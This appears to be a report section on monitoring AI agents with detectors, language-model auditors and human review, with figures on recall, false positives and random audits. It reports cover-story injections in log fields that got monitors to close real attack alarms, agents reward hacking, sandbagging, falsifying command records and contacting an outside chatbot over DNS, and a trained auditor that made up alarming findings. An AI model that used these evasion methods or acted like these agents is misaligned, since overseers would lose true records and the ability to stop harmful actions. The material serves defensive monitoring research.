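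J = recall − FPR − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text. On those runs, the final version had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 7.5%, and it used 15,700 tokens per run instead of 34,300. These results give a J of 0.829.

The score would be a poor guide for the office-assistant company because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of FPR. At the company, an extra point of recall catches one more hijacking every ten days, while an extra point of FPR adds 1,000 false positives a day.

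The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. It contained 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, on tasks that had played no part in the tuning:

| Actions audited | Recall | FPR | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Chosen by the untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
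| Chosen by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and recall by about nine percentage points. The untuned gate saved far fewer tokens and missed most of the unsafe runs, so the choice of actions to check and the instructions given to the model matter more than the number of actions checked. Tuning changed both the rules and the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

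A gate can reduce false positives partly because each audit is another chance to misjudge a harmless run. If every audit had an independent 1% chance of a wrong verdict, eight audits would wrongly flag 7.7% of safe runs and two would flag 2%. But the measured difference is uncertain. The tuned gate flagged four of the 68 safe runs and the full audit flagged eight. On a separate validation set of 33 safe runs, tuning doubled the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 24.2%.

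Ten unsafe runs were caught only by the full audit. In five of them, the gate had skipped the crucial action, which shows how a first stage limits recall. Two of those actions were web browser clicks for which the log recorded only the button's number, not its label, so no rule could have recognised what the agent was clicking. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

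Claude's provider sometimes refused to process an audit because the trace contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a detection when calculating recall. Refusals account for 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections. Without refusals, recall would be at least 55.6% for the tuned gate and at least 64.2% for the full audit. In one case the provider refused because a task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word stopped the refusal. Treating refusals as alarms is safer than ignoring them, but harmless sessions that contain such words will then add to the false positives.

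An FPR of 5.9% would mean about 5,900 false positives a day at the office-assistant company, so the gated audit would need another stage after it or a much stricter rule for flagging a run.

### Language models as auditors of agent logs

After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from the AI evaluation organisation METR had about 1,300 long transcripts to read. They used language models for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They warned that the models might have made errors nobody caught, and that one model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

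Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well such auditors work. They used METR's collection of logs from agents doing software and research tasks. People had labelled part of the collection for misbehaviour. Five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task (for example, by editing the function that grades it), and sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

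At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is weaker evidence about real agents, because most of the sandbagging was artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its recorded reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

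OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* appears to describe the same study. It reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct ones, a precision of 40%. With a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 3.3% of the logs would have to contain misbehaviour to give that precision.

Some kinds of misbehaviour may be nearly that common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success. At a base rate of 2%, the same auditor would have a precision of 29%, compared with 0.2% at the office-assistant company's much lower base rate.

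Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors are unsuitable where someone needs to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The reason is that a known error rate can be subtracted. If an auditor flags a share f of all sessions, then:

base rate = (f − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

If an auditor with the same 98% recall and 5% false-positive rate flags 6.86% of sessions, the estimated base rate is (0.0686 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05), or 2%. Nobody has to review individual alarms to get this estimate.

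This works only if the behaviour is common compared with the uncertainty in the FPR. At the company, hijackings raise the flagged share only from 5% to 5.009%. A small normality shift could easily raise the true FPR to 5.1%, and if the formula still used 5%, it would give a base rate more than ten times too high.

### When a language model closes alarms

A second stage can also remove real attacks from the reviewers' queue. Canale measured this in the simulated company used earlier to compare detectors under a budget of ten false positives a day. A language model read each alarm produced by combining signals weighted by rarity, along with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close the alarm as benign. The simulation included harmless activity that resembled attacks, such as emergency repairs, nightly backups and product launches.

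| Second stage | False positives a day | Of which look-alikes | Detected attacks left for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 16.0 | 39 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 2.0 | 22 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits | 7.3 | 3.3 | 28 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 27 of 39 |

Both models dismissed about 90% of the false positives, but they also dismissed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks. The look-alikes were harder to dismiss than other harmless activity. Gemini 4 kept about 17% of the look-alikes and 4% of the other false positives, so look-alikes rose from half of the false positives before review to four-fifths of those that remained.

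If the office-assistant company's second stage performed like Gemini 4, it would keep about 69% of the flagged attacks and 10% of the flagged benign sessions. Reviewers would receive about six hijackings and 500 false positives a day. The number of false positives would fall between the two cases in the earlier table, but recall would be lower than in either.

Attackers can make these mistakes more likely. Cover stories hidden in log fields, such as a note that the reliability team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix, worked better than plain commands like "ignore previous instructions", which rarely worked. Canale let a program write such stories into fields an attacker controls, see the verdict and try again. Of the attacks flash-lite had not already closed, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and that figure did not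 rise within four attempts.

A company can limit which alarms the model may close. In the version with limits, flash-lite could close an alarm only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detector's risk score was below 0.9. These limits recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false positives a day.

Canale's recommended system also starts with better detection rules and sends the riskiest alarms straight to people. Over three simulations, its detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, only 25 of which depended on Gemini 4's review. The model filtered out none of those 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it filtered out four of the 23 attacks that depended on its review.

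In the first three simulations, the system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the attacks that reached it in those simulations. The missed attacks never reached it, so a better language model would not have caught them.

### How quickly people can respond

An automated auditor's scores can help a person find what the auditor itself misses. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic with three saboteur models, the auditor exposed only one by itself. A person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

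Human review takes time, however. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an external chatbot through DNS. A monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An office assistant can send out a contact file in seconds, so a review this slow would come too late to stop it.

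Automatic responses are faster but less reliable. In one of Canale's experiments, when the language model's verdicts triggered containment, the system stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and required six human reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless look-alikes. When a person checked every alarm, the system stopped 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 daily reviews. The office-assistant company could delay only the few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a large file to a new address, and let the rest continue during review.

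### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers' verdicts cover an unusual selection of sessions, which limits their value as labels for improving a detector. In the company's better case, people label about 108 of 100,000 sessions a day, and the unlabelled sessions include about two hijackings.

Verdicts on alarms therefore measure precision but not recall. If attackers invented a method that scores below the first threshold and used it 50 times a day, reviewers would still receive the same eight hijackings and 100 false positives.

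The gap also affects recalibration. The company can use labelled alarms to work out how many false positives a higher threshold would remove and how many known hijackings it would miss, but not how many more hijackings a lower threshold would catch, because nobody has checked the sessions below the current one. If the company relies only on these labels, it will find evidence for raising the threshold more easily than for lowering it.

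If the company treats every unreviewed session as benign when it updates the model, about two hijackings a day enter the training data. If reviewers also wrongly clear 17% of true alarms, the error rate in Moosmann and colleagues' small study, between one and two more hijackings a day will enter the data labelled as checked by a person.

Verdicts can also train the second stage, but the outcome depends on how the training rewards each decision. Canale trained a small language model to sort alarms. It earned 1 point for closing a false positive, nothing for sending one to review, 0.5 for sending an attack to review, and lost 1 for closing an attack. If an alarm has probability p of being an attack, the expected rewards are:

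closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to review: 0.5p

Closing an alarm has the higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that the session is a hijacking, is below 0.4. At the office-assistant company, only nine of about 5,009 flagged sessions are hijackings, so p is about 0.002 before the model reads the trace. A model that maximized expected reward would close an alarm unless its trace contained strong evidence of an attack.

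Before this training, the small model wrongly closed 36% of alarms caused by attack types it had not seen. Afterwards it closed 43% to 86% of them, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples instead reduced the share to 13%.

Rewards can also push a model towards raising false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They switched to comparing pairs of investigations, but the auditor raised too many false positives unless they also included models without hidden behaviours. A company that trained its second stage only on confirmed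 attacks could expect a similar problem with false positives.

### Random audits

The company can address missing labels by reviewing some sessions chosen at random, regardless of their scores. Every session then has a known chance of being labelled, so the company can estimate what its alarms miss.

Audits find more missed attacks among closed alarms than among unflagged sessions. Each day, the company's language model closes about 4,900 sessions that the detector flagged, and about 0.9 of them are hijackings, or one in 5,400. The detector leaves another 95,000 sessions unflagged, and these contain about one hijacking. An audit of a closed alarm is therefore about 17 times as likely to find a missed hijacking as an audit of an unflagged session. With 50 audits a day, the company would find one every 109 days on average if it audited only closed alarms, but one every five years if it audited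 only unflagged sessions.

The company can audit both groups and correct for the different sampling rates by dividing each hijacking it finds by the chance that the session was picked. With 50 audits in each group, a hijacking found among the closed alarms counts as 98, and one found among the unflagged sessions counts as 1,900. The daily estimate would almost always be zero, and it would be far too high on the rare day when an audit finds a hijacking. It would be accurate only when averaged over a long period, and by then both the attacks and normal behaviour may have changed.

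Random audits are much better at finding frequent problems than rare ones. If a new kind of attack affected 1% of unflagged sessions, 50 audits a day would have a 97% chance of finding a case within a week. Audits can also supply benign sessions for conformal calibration. Labelled alarms cannot, because they all scored high. But collecting the 9,999 sessions needed for a false-positive rate of 0.01% would take about 200 days at 50 a day.

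A language model could audit many more sessions than people can. Reading 5,000 random unflagged sessions a day would double its work. If it passed 90% of hijackings and 1% of ordinary benign sessions to reviewers, it would find one missed hijacking about every three weeks and add 50 false positives a day. If the company used the same model for the second stage and the audit, the audit would also share any blind spots of the second stage.

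The company can also estimate recall by hijacking its own agents in test sessions and counting how many of these planted attacks reach the reviewers. A hundred planted attacks give a usable estimate in a day, whereas random audits might need years. Canale similarly uses fresh simulated attacks every night to check that detection still works. Such tests measure recall only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant, so the company still needs random audits for the others.

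Random audits may also deter misconduct by agents. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) start from the economics of law enforcement, in which a penalty deters someone if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from misconduct. An audit rate of 1% is then enough if the penalty is more than 100 times the gain. People's limited wealth restricts the penalties they can pay, but an AI developer sets the penalties in an agent's training. They find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which sessions will be audited.

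This argument applies to agents that pursue their own aims and respond to penalties in training. It applies less to hijacking, because an outside attacker loses little when an audit exposes one hijacked session.

Gans and Holden also warn that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. During the July 2026 evaluation, some agents developed ways to falsify the record of their commands. If an agent alters its trace, the detector, the language model and the reviewers all work from a false record, and a random audit will label the session benign. Rein therefore argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. The office-assistant company could record tool calls at the gateway, as Liu and colleagues do, and store them where its agents can add entries but not change or delete them.
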